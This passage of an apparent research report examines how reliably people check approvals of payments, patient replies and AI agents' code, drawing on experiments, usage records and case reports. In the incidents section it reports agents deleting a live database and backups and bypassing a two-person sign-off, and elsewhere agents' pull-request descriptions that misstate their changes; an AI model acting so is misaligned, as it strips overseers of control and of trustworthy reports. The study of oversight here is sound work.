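In some messaging apps, two people can compare "fingerprints", long codes derived from the encryption keys, to confirm that nobody is intercepting their conversation. If an attacker has substituted a key, the fingerprints will differ, perhaps only slightly. The codes are meaningless to the people reading them, so they can't judge whether a fingerprint looks plausible and can check it only by comparing it with the other one.

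Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, had 1,047 people compare key fingerprints in six written formats. People missed about 10% of the near-matches in the usual format, a string of the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F, which did worst. They missed about 6% with plain digits and about 3% with made-up English sentences, which did best.

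Even the worst of these results is far better than the 61% that AlZomai and colleagues found for a one-digit change. The tasks differed in many ways, but the most important difference is probably that Dechand's participants were asked to compare codes and did little else, while the bank customers were trying to make a payment and the comparison was an extra step.

Tan, Bauer and colleagues (2017) found much higher failure rates in *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?*, in which 661 people compared fingerprints under conditions meant to be realistic. The simulated attack succeeded 6% of the time with the best fingerprint design and 72% with the worst. Some designs showed the fingerprint as a picture. These were quick to compare, but their reliability varied.

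Tan and colleagues also tested a design in which people pick the matching fingerprint from several options instead of answering whether two match. It performed poorly, even though it stops people from clicking "yes" without reading. A likely reason is that people pick the option that looks closest, and an attacker's near-match will usually look closer than the alternatives. A payment screen that asked the employee to choose the right account number from a list might have the same weakness if the wrong number resembled the right one.

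The difference between 3% and 10% across formats is large enough to matter, but companies have limited freedom to choose the format. They can print an account number in groups of four, as IBANs normally appear on paper, but they can't turn it into a sentence unless the bank and the supplier do the same.

### Replies to patients

Doctors increasingly answer patients' messages by starting from a draft written by a language model. These drafts are more like an agent's output than bank transfers are, because the doctor didn't write them and has to supply the correct values from memory or the patient's record. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 simulated patient messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. The doctors could send each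 draft unchanged, edit it, or write their own reply.

The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the replies containing errors without editing them. On average, they missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one of the 20 doctors addressed all four.

If the doctors missed about 67% of the errors but sent only about 40% of the faulty drafts unedited, then in roughly a quarter of cases they edited the draft but left the error in. They might have softened a sentence or added a greeting. Hospitals that count edits as a sign of careful review would class those replies as reviewed, which is a reason to be wary of edit rates wherever people correct an AI's work.

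The share of doctors who caught all four errors, one in 20, follows more or less from the average detection rate. If every doctor had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, the chance of catching all four would be about 1 in 80. For half the doctors to catch all four, the detection rate would have to be about 84% per error.

The patients were simulated, and a doctor who knows the person may notice things that a volunteer doesn't. On the other hand, 4 of the 18 drafts were wrong, which is presumably more than a hospital would tolerate. Reviewers in practice would therefore see errors less often, and there is good evidence that rarer errors are easier to miss.

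### Rare errors

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects, a simplified version of screening luggage. The researchers varied how often a tool was present without making the searches harder. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

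Part of the explanation is that people learn to stop searching sooner when almost no images contain a target, because a quick "nothing there" is nearly always right. They also become less willing to call a doubtful object a target.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) questioned how much of this effect was a failure to see the target. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, they let people take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. Their participants had seen the target but had pressed the usual key out of habit. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) replied with *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, which used harder images resembling X-rayed bags. This time, letting people correct an answer didn't remove the effect. The two results are compatible if easy searches produce mostly wrong key presses and hard ones produce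 failures to see the target. Both kinds of error matter when someone is approving payments, since clicking "approve" out of habit also sends the money.

Professionals doing their normal work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped test cases into the ordinary workload of radiologists screening for breast cancer. Fewer than one scan in a hundred in that workload shows cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test cases. When half of the scans in a session showed cancer, the miss rate was 12%.

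An earlier study, *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur, Rockette and colleagues, 2003), seemed to contradict this. It varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28% and found no significant difference in accuracy. But it measured accuracy by how well readers' ratings separated abnormal images from normal ones, regardless of how willing readers were to flag an image as abnormal. If rarity mainly makes people less willing to flag, that measure won't detect the effect.

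It would be easy to conclude that a more reliable agent is more dangerous, because its reviewers stop paying attention. The numbers from the tool search don't support that. If they carried over to payments, the result for every 1,000 payments would be:

| Share of payments with an error | Errors | Miss rate | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

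When the agent's error rate falls from one in ten payments to one in a hundred, the number of errors that get through falls from 16 to 3. This roughly fivefold reduction is about half what a company would expect if it assumed its reviewers were as alert as before. Total harm could still rise if the company responded by letting the agent handle far more payments, or larger ones.

In the experiments in this section and the previous two, researchers planted errors in a fifth, a third or half of the outputs, because testing a reviewer on one error in a thousand would take far too long. If the low-prevalence effect applies to payment forms and code as it does to X-rays, reviewers whose agents are usually right would catch a smaller share of errors than these experiments reported. Anthropic's test was an exception, with only one dangerous command per session, and its testers had one of the lowest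 catch rates.

It is uncertain whether the effect applies to comparing two account numbers. Someone searching a cluttered picture for a tool has to decide when to give up, whereas an employee comparing two numbers knows when they have reached the last digit. But the employee can still stop early, and has a reason to do so after a long run of matching numbers.

It is also unclear whether a reviewer's attention depends on how often a form contains any error or on how often a particular field is wrong. In the Northgate example, about one payment in nine contains an error, but only one in a hundred has a wrong account number. If the rate for each field matters, a reviewer could stay alert to amounts while becoming careless about account numbers on the same form.

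## Usage records and interviews: how people review agents at work

In the experiments, researchers planted the errors, so they knew which ones reviewers missed. Records of ordinary work show how people behave when nobody is testing them, but they seldom show how many errors the work contained.

### Prompts, plans and standing rules

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively, though it accepts that most prompts are probably safe.

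An approval rate can't show that review is careless unless we also know how many requests deserved refusal. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 requests are for dangerous commands. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 requests, which could include all five dangerous ones or none. If 100 of the 1,000 were dangerous, users with the same approval rate would have approved at least 70 of them.

The contrast with plans suggests that users don't approve everything automatically. A plan is written in ordinary English and comes before the agent has done the work, when asking for something different takes little effort. A permission prompt interrupts work in progress, often with a command much like the ones before it. But people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% reflects disagreement as well as scrutiny. It doesn't show how many flawed plans users accept.

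Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written by hand at least one rule that lets the agent run shell commands without asking. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share with a handwritten rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

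No one checks the commands these settings cover before they run. That may be sensible if a rule covers only the command that runs a project's tests, but a rule for all Python scripts also allows code that nobody has written yet. The rules also make the 97% figure harder to interpret, because users who have silenced routine prompts review a different mix of commands from those who haven't.

### Harm in flagged sessions

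Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Unrequested harm at that level or above occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, and the rate was higher under manual approval at every severity level the company tested.

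These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flags. The invented numbers below produce the same percentages even though the two modes are equally safe:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
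| Harmful share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.063% |

The real bias could run in either direction, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the system flagged sessions in each mode.

Anthropic also did not assign users to a mode at random. Developers who work on live databases may prefer to approve each step, which would give the manual group more opportunities for serious harm. Auto mode sessions may run longer, which would give them more chances to go wrong. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that a standing rule allowed without a prompt. Finally, a model judged whether each user had asked for the action, and Anthropic does not report comparing its judgments with those of human graders. The result points in the same direction as the company's experiment with 1,053 testers, but it is much weaker evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

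### What developers say they skip

Interviews can show why someone leaves part of an agent's work unread. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed their 17 developers by video for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, then grouped the answers into themes. Twelve of the developers used agents daily, and thirteen had at least seven years' programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

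Developers who checked the agent's plan instead of its code assumed that the agent had followed the plan. One looked at the plan and the result but didn't go through what the agent did in between "line by line". The 39% rejection rate for plans is therefore less reassuring, because people may read a plan carefully instead of reading the work, and an agent can depart from a good plan.

One of those who relied on test results said that developers could treat the code as a "complete black box" if the tests fully captured what was wanted, but insisted that people must review the tests and take full responsibility for them. That condition matters because silent defects pass the supplied tests.

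Skimming was also common. Before sending code on, one developer looked over the method signatures, the lines that name each operation and list its inputs. This would expose an unneeded operation but not a mistake inside a necessary one. The developer also compared the agent's work with its stated reasoning and closing summary, but that comparison can't reveal a mistake that all three share.

Developers also tended to trust the agent when they knew too little to judge its work. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This developer's coverage was complete, but their detection rate may have been low. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though agreement is weak evidence of correctness if both tend to make the same mistakes.

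Most participants rarely watched an agent while it worked. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly, so people who hand over longer jobs may behave differently. The study relied on developers' accounts of their own reviewing and didn't count missed errors. Participants may have left out shortcuts they were unaware of or didn't want to admit to colleagues.

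### Pull requests without a recorded review

A pull request is a proposed code change, with a title and a description, that becomes part of a project when someone merges it. Public pull requests on GitHub provide far more data than interviews. Several studies use the same collection, AIDev, so their findings don't independently confirm one another. AIDev's most-used subset contains 33,596 pull requests that coding agents produced between December 2024 and July 2025.

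Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. AI tools alone reviewed most of the rest, which left about 16% with any review by a person. This looks like neglect of agents' work, but the difference largely disappears in repositories (projects' code collections) that had pull requests from both agents and people:

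| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People reviewed almost the same share of agents' pull requests as of other people's, but their comments differed. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 2% of comments on people's pull requests. The remaining comments ranged from brief messages such as "thanks" to detailed criticism.

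Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, reports that 57.7% of merged pull requests in the AIDev subset were merged within six minutes of opening. Among those with a review or comment, including any from bots, the median time to merge was 2.2 hours. Six minutes is too short for a careful review of a large change, but the developer may have reviewed it before the pull request was opened. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the developer's own account, and the record is the same whether or not the developer has already read the diff in the agent's window.

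The choice of agent affects how much of the conversation is visible. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 288 of 364 manually inspected merged pull requests (79%) showed neither an exchange of feedback nor changes by a reviewer. Human involvement was visible in 29 of 49 pull requests from Copilot but 1 of 167 from Codex. Copilot opens pull requests from its own account, so corrections are more likely to appear on the public page, whereas a Codex user may have made them before the pull request was opened. In another sample, *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests (22%).

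Review practice has changed since AIDev's records ended. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers pull requests from 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, close to the 14% for human pull requests. The median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026. However, half of agent pull requests had no review comments, compared with 38% of human ones.

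The person who started the agent does much of this review. In the average project, that developer was the only person in the discussion on 40.1% of agents' pull requests. Their review counts as independent only if the agent, rather than its user, is treated as the author. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the choice of author determines whether independent review looks more or less common for agents' code than for people's.

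Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 41% of refactorings (code reorganisations meant to leave behaviour unchanged) and 25% of bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects choose what to review based on how risky it seems. Tests may look safe because customers never run them. But a faulty test that nobody read could let errors through in many later changes if developers rely on passing tests instead of reading the code.

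### Repeat reviewers

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used AIDev to track 400 people over time, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of reviewers' records to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their latest tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories did not rise over the period.

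Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after repeated good experiences. But they had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the period. If the code improved, reviewers would have had more reason to approve and less to comment on. Approvals usually need fewer comments anyway, so the two trends aren't independent signs of carelessness. Comments also record little of what reviewers think. In the same collection, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that the median comment was 11 words long.

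The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that may have been waiting, but the record doesn't separate waiting from reading.

Agarwal and colleagues see a conflict between these results and their own finding that unreviewed merges became rarer. Both could be true, because a project can review a larger share of its agents' changes while each reviewer examines them less closely. The results also cover different periods, since AIDev's records end in July 2025.

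### Which parts of a change attract comments

*Does Order Matter?*, the largest study of how comments are spread across files, covers pull requests in general, not just agents'. In 330,343 pull requests with several files, it found that each additional file cut the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, those odds are about half as high in a ten-file change as in a two-file change.

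Files that got more attention from reviewers didn't consistently have fewer bugs. Of the files listed first, 56.7% later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth, and files with more comments were no less likely to need one. This doesn't prove that comments are useless, because complicated code gets more comments and has more bugs.

Reviewers of agents' code mostly comment on the code in the diff. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that only 6.5% named existing code outside the change. In one of these, the reviewer told the agent to use an existing project function that someone reading only the diff could not have known about. The percentage doesn't measure how often such comments were needed, but it fits the experiments in which people checked what they were shown and missed problems elsewhere.

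### Descriptions that don't match the code

Reviewers probably notice the description more than any other part of a pull request. It comes before the code, is shorter and easier to read, and indicates what to look for. A reviewer may then search the diff for the changes it lists and stop after finding them. If the agent wrote both the description and the code, it has in effect chosen which changes the reviewer checks.

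Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, measured how often agents' pull request descriptions disagree with the code. They scored 23,247 pull requests on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the types of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the kind of task. 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch by this measure. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot.

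The true rate is uncertain. The researchers judged 600 pull requests by hand and found that the scores had flagged only 55% of the clear mismatches, and that about a quarter of the flags were false. If those error rates are accurate, the true rate is about 2.4%.

The researchers also classified 432 descriptions that they had judged partly or wholly wrong. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that the code didn't contain, and 22.0% understated what had changed. Understatements are harder to catch, because a reviewer can look for a claimed change and find it missing but has no reason to look for a change the description omits. For example, a description might say "Add refund line to invoices" when the diff also removes the rule that stops duplicate payments. A reviewer who checked only the refund line would conclude that the description was accurate.

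Projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the others. This gap may not mean that reviewers usually notice mismatches, because much of it comes from Copilot, which had only 8 of its 234 mismatched pull requests merged. Some of those were probably unfinished drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and "work in progress" labels. Based on the counts for the other four agents, projects merged about 62% of mismatched pull requests and 82% of the rest. Most of those agents' mismatches therefore didn't prevent a merge, whether or not anyone noticed them.

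By contrast, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were consistently close in meaning to their diffs. The two results are compatible if bad mismatches are rare. However, a description can be on the right topic and still get one detail wrong. For example, the faulty billing function in *Looks Fine to Me* ignored refunds, but the description "Adds up approved charges and subtracts refunds" would probably still be scored as close to it in meaning.

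### What an approval record leaves out

Logs can record which account approved a change, when, and in which version, along with any edits or comments, but they can't show what the reviewer read or which errors the reviewer missed. Sometimes they can't even show whether a person was involved. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a financial software startup where every ordinary change to the main code needed approval from someone other than its author. Manji, the technical lead, ran agent sessions that reviewed colleagues' changes and submitted approvals through Manji's account. Of 263 merges from 3 October 2026, 71 had only such approvals. Manji had made some of the decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which.

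The startup's records show that the speed of an approval and the length of its written review can be misleading signs of how carefully an engineer checked the change. On 14 October, one engineer approved eight pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of several hundred characters. One of the company's two engineers told Manji that AI agents read the code and draft such reviews, and the engineer then checks the findings and decides. That engineer usually read a good part of a change, "but not every line", and said that approving an unchanged diff again took almost no effort. The log counts these repeat approvals the same as any others.

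Logs can therefore overstate review when people approve without reading, and understate it when people read without commenting. Interviews help to explain the patterns, but developers' accounts don't always match the records. One participant in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that agents' additions to existing code sometimes got stricter review than a person's would. In the repositories that Yu and colleagues studied, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than people's in January 2025, but by June they approved agents' changes about ten percentage points more often. The two studies covered different developers, so the records don't contradict the participant's account, but review habits can change faster than people's descriptions of them.

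Interviews and records match more closely on what makes a review useful. Both of the startup's engineers told Manji that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. One ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the automatic checks had passed. The same engineer approved two other changes on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes went into the product's main code without the fix.

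## Case reports: approved transactions and changes with an unread error

Case reports start from a known error and work back to the people who approved it, so they can show what usage records leave out, such as what a reviewer saw and believed. They can't show how often approvals fail, because courts and journalists look into an approval when it has gone wrong, and nobody writes up the similar ones that were fine or that hid an error nobody found. Also, the reviewers in the two bank cases below were checking forms filled in by other people, not by AI agents.

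### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but mistakenly also sent them almost $900 million of its own money. The facts are unusually well documented because some of the lenders refused to return the money and the dispute went to trial. The federal appeals court ruling, *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2d Cir. 2022), repeats the trial judge's findings almost word for word.

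The payment was awkward to enter. Five lenders were exchanging their shares of an old loan for shares of a new one, and Revlon had decided to pay interest to all the lenders on the same day. In Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, the easiest way to do this was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Flexcube sent payments out of the bank by default, so staff had to override that setting and direct the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account" inside the bank.

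The override required three fields, PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND, to point to the wash account. The employee who entered the payment set only PRINCIPAL. According to the law firm Lowenstein, the resulting screen showed the PRINCIPAL row pointing to an internal account and an instruction to overwrite the default switched on. The entry would look complete to anyone who didn't know that the other two fields also had to be set.

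Citibank's rules required three people to approve a transaction like this, a procedure it called "six-eye" review.

| Role | What the person did | What the person believed |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Entered the payment and set PRINCIPAL to the wash account | This would keep the principal in the bank |
| Checker | Reviewed the entries and told the approver that the principal was set to go to the wash account | The same |
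| Approver | Reviewed the transaction and agreed that the principal was going to the wash account | The same |

When the checker released the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank. He expected that, because the bank meant to send out $7.8 million in interest. The warning didn't give the actual amount, which was about $902 million.

On the judge's findings, this review was not careless. All three people looked at the transaction, and the field they relied on was correct. Their instructions were to "pay the Principal to the Wash Account", and the screen had a field called PRINCIPAL with the wash account in it. An employee who compared the form with the instructions word by word would have found a match. The software's manual explained that all three fields mattered, so checking the form against the manual would have helped the approvers more than taking extra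 care.

The case also shows that a second or third reviewer adds little when everyone holds the same false belief. If each of the three had independently had a one-in-five chance of missing the error, all three would have missed it less than 1% of the time. But anyone who believes that PRINCIPAL is enough will approve the payment every time. The maker and checker worked for a contractor based in India and the approver was a senior manager in Delaware, but neither distance nor seniority produced a different view. Each reviewer also received the previous one's conclusion along with the work.

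Citibank discovered the mistake the next day. The trial judge let lenders keep about $500 million, but the Second Circuit overturned that judgment in 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan wasn't yet due.

### The $81 trillion credit

In the Northgate example, the employee always checks the amount. Two people at Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, missed an error in that field in April 2024, when the bank credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of the intended $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025) reported the error in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, based on an internal account and people familiar with the event.

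In mid-March, a check for possible sanctions violations blocked four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank quickly cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. Technology staff told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a back-up screen that the bank rarely used. The amount field on this screen was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second employee, assigned to check the entry, also missed the error, and the bank processed the payment at the start of the next business day.

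A third employee caught the error 90 minutes after the credit went through, when they noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

The $81 trillion credit was about 290 billion times the intended $280. Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, put the bank's market value at about $150 billion, so the credit was more than 500 times what the bank was worth. Anyone who read that figure and compared it with $280 would have stopped the payment. Most likely, neither person read the whole figure, although a long row of digits on a cumbersome screen may also have been hard to read. Gandel and Franklin don't report what either person looked at. They also don't explain how 15 extra zeros produced $81 trillion, since 280 followed by 15 zeros would be 280 quadrillion.

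This case shows that people can overlook even a prominent field. The payment had been stuck for weeks, first over a sanctions query and then because of a technical fault, so the people handling it may have been wondering whether it would go through, and they had no reason to doubt the amount. Paulisch and colleagues saw something similar in Berlin, where people who had struggled with a faulty confirmation device wanted only to finish. The pre-filled zeros also made the error easier to miss, because someone used to an empty amount field would expect it to contain only what they had typed.

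The third employee didn't need to reread the form because the balances independently showed a problem. Software could have caught the error earlier. Citigroup told Lake that the bank could never have executed a payment of this size and that its controls would have kept any funds from leaving. If so, the bank had a limit on outgoing money but apparently no effective limit on the screen where the employee entered the amount. A rule rejecting any entry larger than the bank's total assets would have required no attention from reviewers, though it would not have caught a smaller error, such as $280 entered as $820.

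Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before, according to an internal report that Gandel and Franklin saw. They call an error a near miss if the bank processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. Former regulators and bank risk managers told them that near misses of this size were unusual in the US industry. But banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no comprehensive public figures to check this against. We also can't infer much about the quality of checking from ten errors without knowing how many payments the staff checked.

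### A missing annotation in the Linux kernel

Sasha Levin, a developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), used a language model to write a small patch, or code change, that became part of version 6.15. At a conference in June 2025, he presented it as an example of the small, well-defined work that models do well. According to Corbet's article for the Linux news site LWN, *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (2025), the model wrote all the code and the patch description, and Levin reviewed and tested the result.

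The patch replaced a hand-built hash table, a structure for fast lookups, with the kernel's standard version. The old code gave the table's size as 128, while the new code had to give it as an exponent of two, so the model correctly changed 128 to 7. It also correctly removed a step that the standard version made unnecessary. But it also removed the annotation "__read_mostly", which marks data that the kernel often reads and seldom changes. The annotation lets the kernel store this data away from data that changes often, which can make reading faster.

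The missing annotation came up in the comments below the article within three days of its publication. The maintainer who had accepted the patch wrote in *ReviewGPT* (nevets, 2025) that he had missed the removal because he thought Levin had written the code and wouldn't have taken the annotation out without mentioning it. Levin wrote in *No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?* (sashal, 2025) that he had missed it too, although he had written the standard hash table code himself.

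The deletion was hard to see partly because the annotation stood at the end of the line that declared the old table, and the patch replaced that line with a new one. A reviewer would naturally check whether the new line was right, and it was. To notice the loss, the reviewer would have had to check what had happened to each part of the old line. Other parts had been removed for good reasons, so missing text wasn't suspicious in itself. Levin's expertise may not have helped much, because it concerned the code that the patch was switching to, and the error was the loss of something from the old code.

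Testing was unlikely to reveal the problem, since the annotation can affect the program's speed but not its results. The patch description didn't mention the removal, and the maintainer took that as evidence that Levin hadn't removed anything important. This inference is sensible when the author is a careful human, because a person who deletes an annotation by hand has usually decided to. A model can drop the annotation while rewriting the line, without anyone having decided to remove it, and the patch looks the same in both cases. A reader commenting on Corbet's article argued more generally that reviewers learn from experience to look for the mistakes that well-meaning people make, and that a model can make other kinds.

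The two men disagreed about what should change. In LWN's *Comments on "Supporting kernel development with large language models"* (2025), the maintainer wrote that he would have looked harder and caught the error if he had known a model wrote the patch. He had suspected that it came from an automated tool and had thought about asking. Levin pointed out that kernel developers had been submitting patches from automated tools for over a decade without a special tag. The maintainer replied that developers nearly always disclose the use of such tools in the description, and that he also includes his script so others can check it.

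He may well be right that disclosure would have helped, but he made this judgement after learning where the error was. When Khojah and colleagues labelled code as AI-written, reviewers looked at it for longer but didn't seem to inspect it more thoroughly. His other suggestion, to remove the annotation in a separate patch, seems stronger. He thought it could probably be removed because the table is used only for diagnostic output whose speed isn't critical. The deletion would have been the entire change in that patch, and a reviewer could hardly have overlooked it.

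The defect therefore did little practical harm, but the argument lasted longer than that harm justified. Corbet traced the kernel community's debate about AI tools that summer to his article on Levin's talk.

### Cryptocurrency transfers

A cryptocurrency address is a long string of letters and digits, and many wallet programs shorten it on screen to the first and last few characters. Some owners have compared only those characters before sending money, and lost it because the address differed in the middle and belonged to someone else. An Ethereum address has 40 characters after its standard prefix, each with 16 possible values, so someone who compares the first four and last four has checked a fifth of it. Only about one in 4.3 billion unrelated addresses would match in all eight places, which makes the check ample protection against picking a wrong address by chance, but it doesn't protect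 against an address that somebody chose because it resembles the right one.

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that required several people to sign large transfers. The signers approved what appeared to be a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. They didn't verify what the transaction would really do, which was to give the thieves control of the wallet. Their signing devices received the real transaction, but not in a form that a person could easily read. As in Haupert and Gabert's banking experiment, the familiar screen was unreliable, but the bank customers had a readable invoice to compare it with.

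### Incidents involving AI agents

It is hard to find a well-documented case from 2026 in which a person approved an agent's payment, order or change that was partly wrong. In the best-known incidents where agents caused damage, nobody approved the harmful step. Wang and colleagues, who classified 695 incidents from two public databases, describe a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31. Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours in December 2025, after inheriting an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off. These incidents may be good arguments for requiring approval, but they aren't evidence of how well people check the work they approve.

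Wang and colleagues list four ways an approval step can fail. The agent may skip it, it may not exist for the one operation that matters, the agent may inherit the approver's authority, or approval may become a formality. Only the last involves a person who could have checked the output but didn't check enough of it.

The databases may contain more cases of this kind, but neither records whether an approval step existed or how many actions the agent took after a person was last involved. In 152 of the 695 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In some of these incidents, a person may have approved the output after a partial check, while in others nobody may have seen it. The researchers' classification can't separate these cases, because it groups users who approve a plan with users who see only a summary afterwards.

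Two of the incidents come close. Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with invented academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, produced with the help of a language model. An academic outside the firm found them after publication. Somebody at Deloitte presumably approved the report, but Wang and colleagues don't describe that review, and the system was closer to a writing assistant than an agent. In the other incident, Lovable's agent, which builds websites and apps, wrote an access rule backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. There is no record of whether anyone read the rule before publishing.

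The startup that Manji described has approval records from 2026, but its engineer had noticed the two faulty figures, so they weren't missed errors.

### Where each approval failed

These cases include errors that the screen hid, errors that nobody read and errors that approvers misjudged.

| Case | What was wrong | Was it on the screen? | Most likely reason for the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revlon payment | Two fields left at their default | Yes | Approvers thought one field was enough |
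| $81 trillion credit | Amount | Yes, though perhaps hard to read | Neither person read the whole figure |
| Kernel patch | Annotation removed | Yes, in the old line | Reviewers didn't compare the old line with the new one |
| Cryptocurrency addresses | Middle characters | Often not | Owners compared only the two ends |
| Bybit | What the transaction would do | Not in readable form | Signers relied on a misleading display |

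The evidence behind the last column is uneven. For the Revlon payment, a judge heard testimony and made findings about what each person believed. For the kernel patch, the people involved wrote two short explanations after the error became public. For the $81 trillion credit, the reason is inferred from the size of the mistake.

In the Revlon case, larger labels on the FRONT and FUND fields would have done little to help people who thought those fields were irrelevant. If the screen had shown the total about to leave the bank, they could have seen their mistake without understanding the software. A wallet program can show the whole address, but this only helps if the owner reads the middle of it.

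These cases also make errors of this kind seem to come to light more often than they do. Missing money shows up in account balances, and a large enough loss ends up in court or in the newspapers. Neither usually happens with a wrong cost centre or a dropped annotation. Levin chose the patch for his talk because he thought it was a good one, and the dropped annotation became public only as a result.

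## Measurements of what full checking costs

A company has to decide how much to check before it knows which payment is wrong, and it pays for every check that finds nothing. In hindsight, that expense looks small next to the almost $900 million that would have stayed in Citibank if someone had checked two more fields against the software manual.

### When a check is worth making

A check pays for itself when

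p × d × L > k

where p is the chance that the field is wrong, d is the detection rate, L is the loss that catching the error avoids, and k is the cost of the check.

Suppose the account number is wrong in 0.5% of payments, a reviewer who looks it up notices 90% of the wrong ones, and each wrong number that gets through costs $2,000. Each check then saves 0.005 × 0.9 × $2,000, or $9 on average. If it takes 20 seconds of an employee's time at $60 an hour, it costs about $0.33. With smaller losses, the same check can stop being worthwhile:

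| Loss from an error | Average saving per check | Cost of the check | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $9.00 | $0.33 | Yes |
| $200 | $0.90 | $0.33 | Yes |
| $20 | $0.09 | $0.33 | No |

The check breaks even when each error would cost about $74. For account numbers, where each error would cost $2,000, the check costs more than it saves only if fewer than about 1 in 5,400 are wrong.

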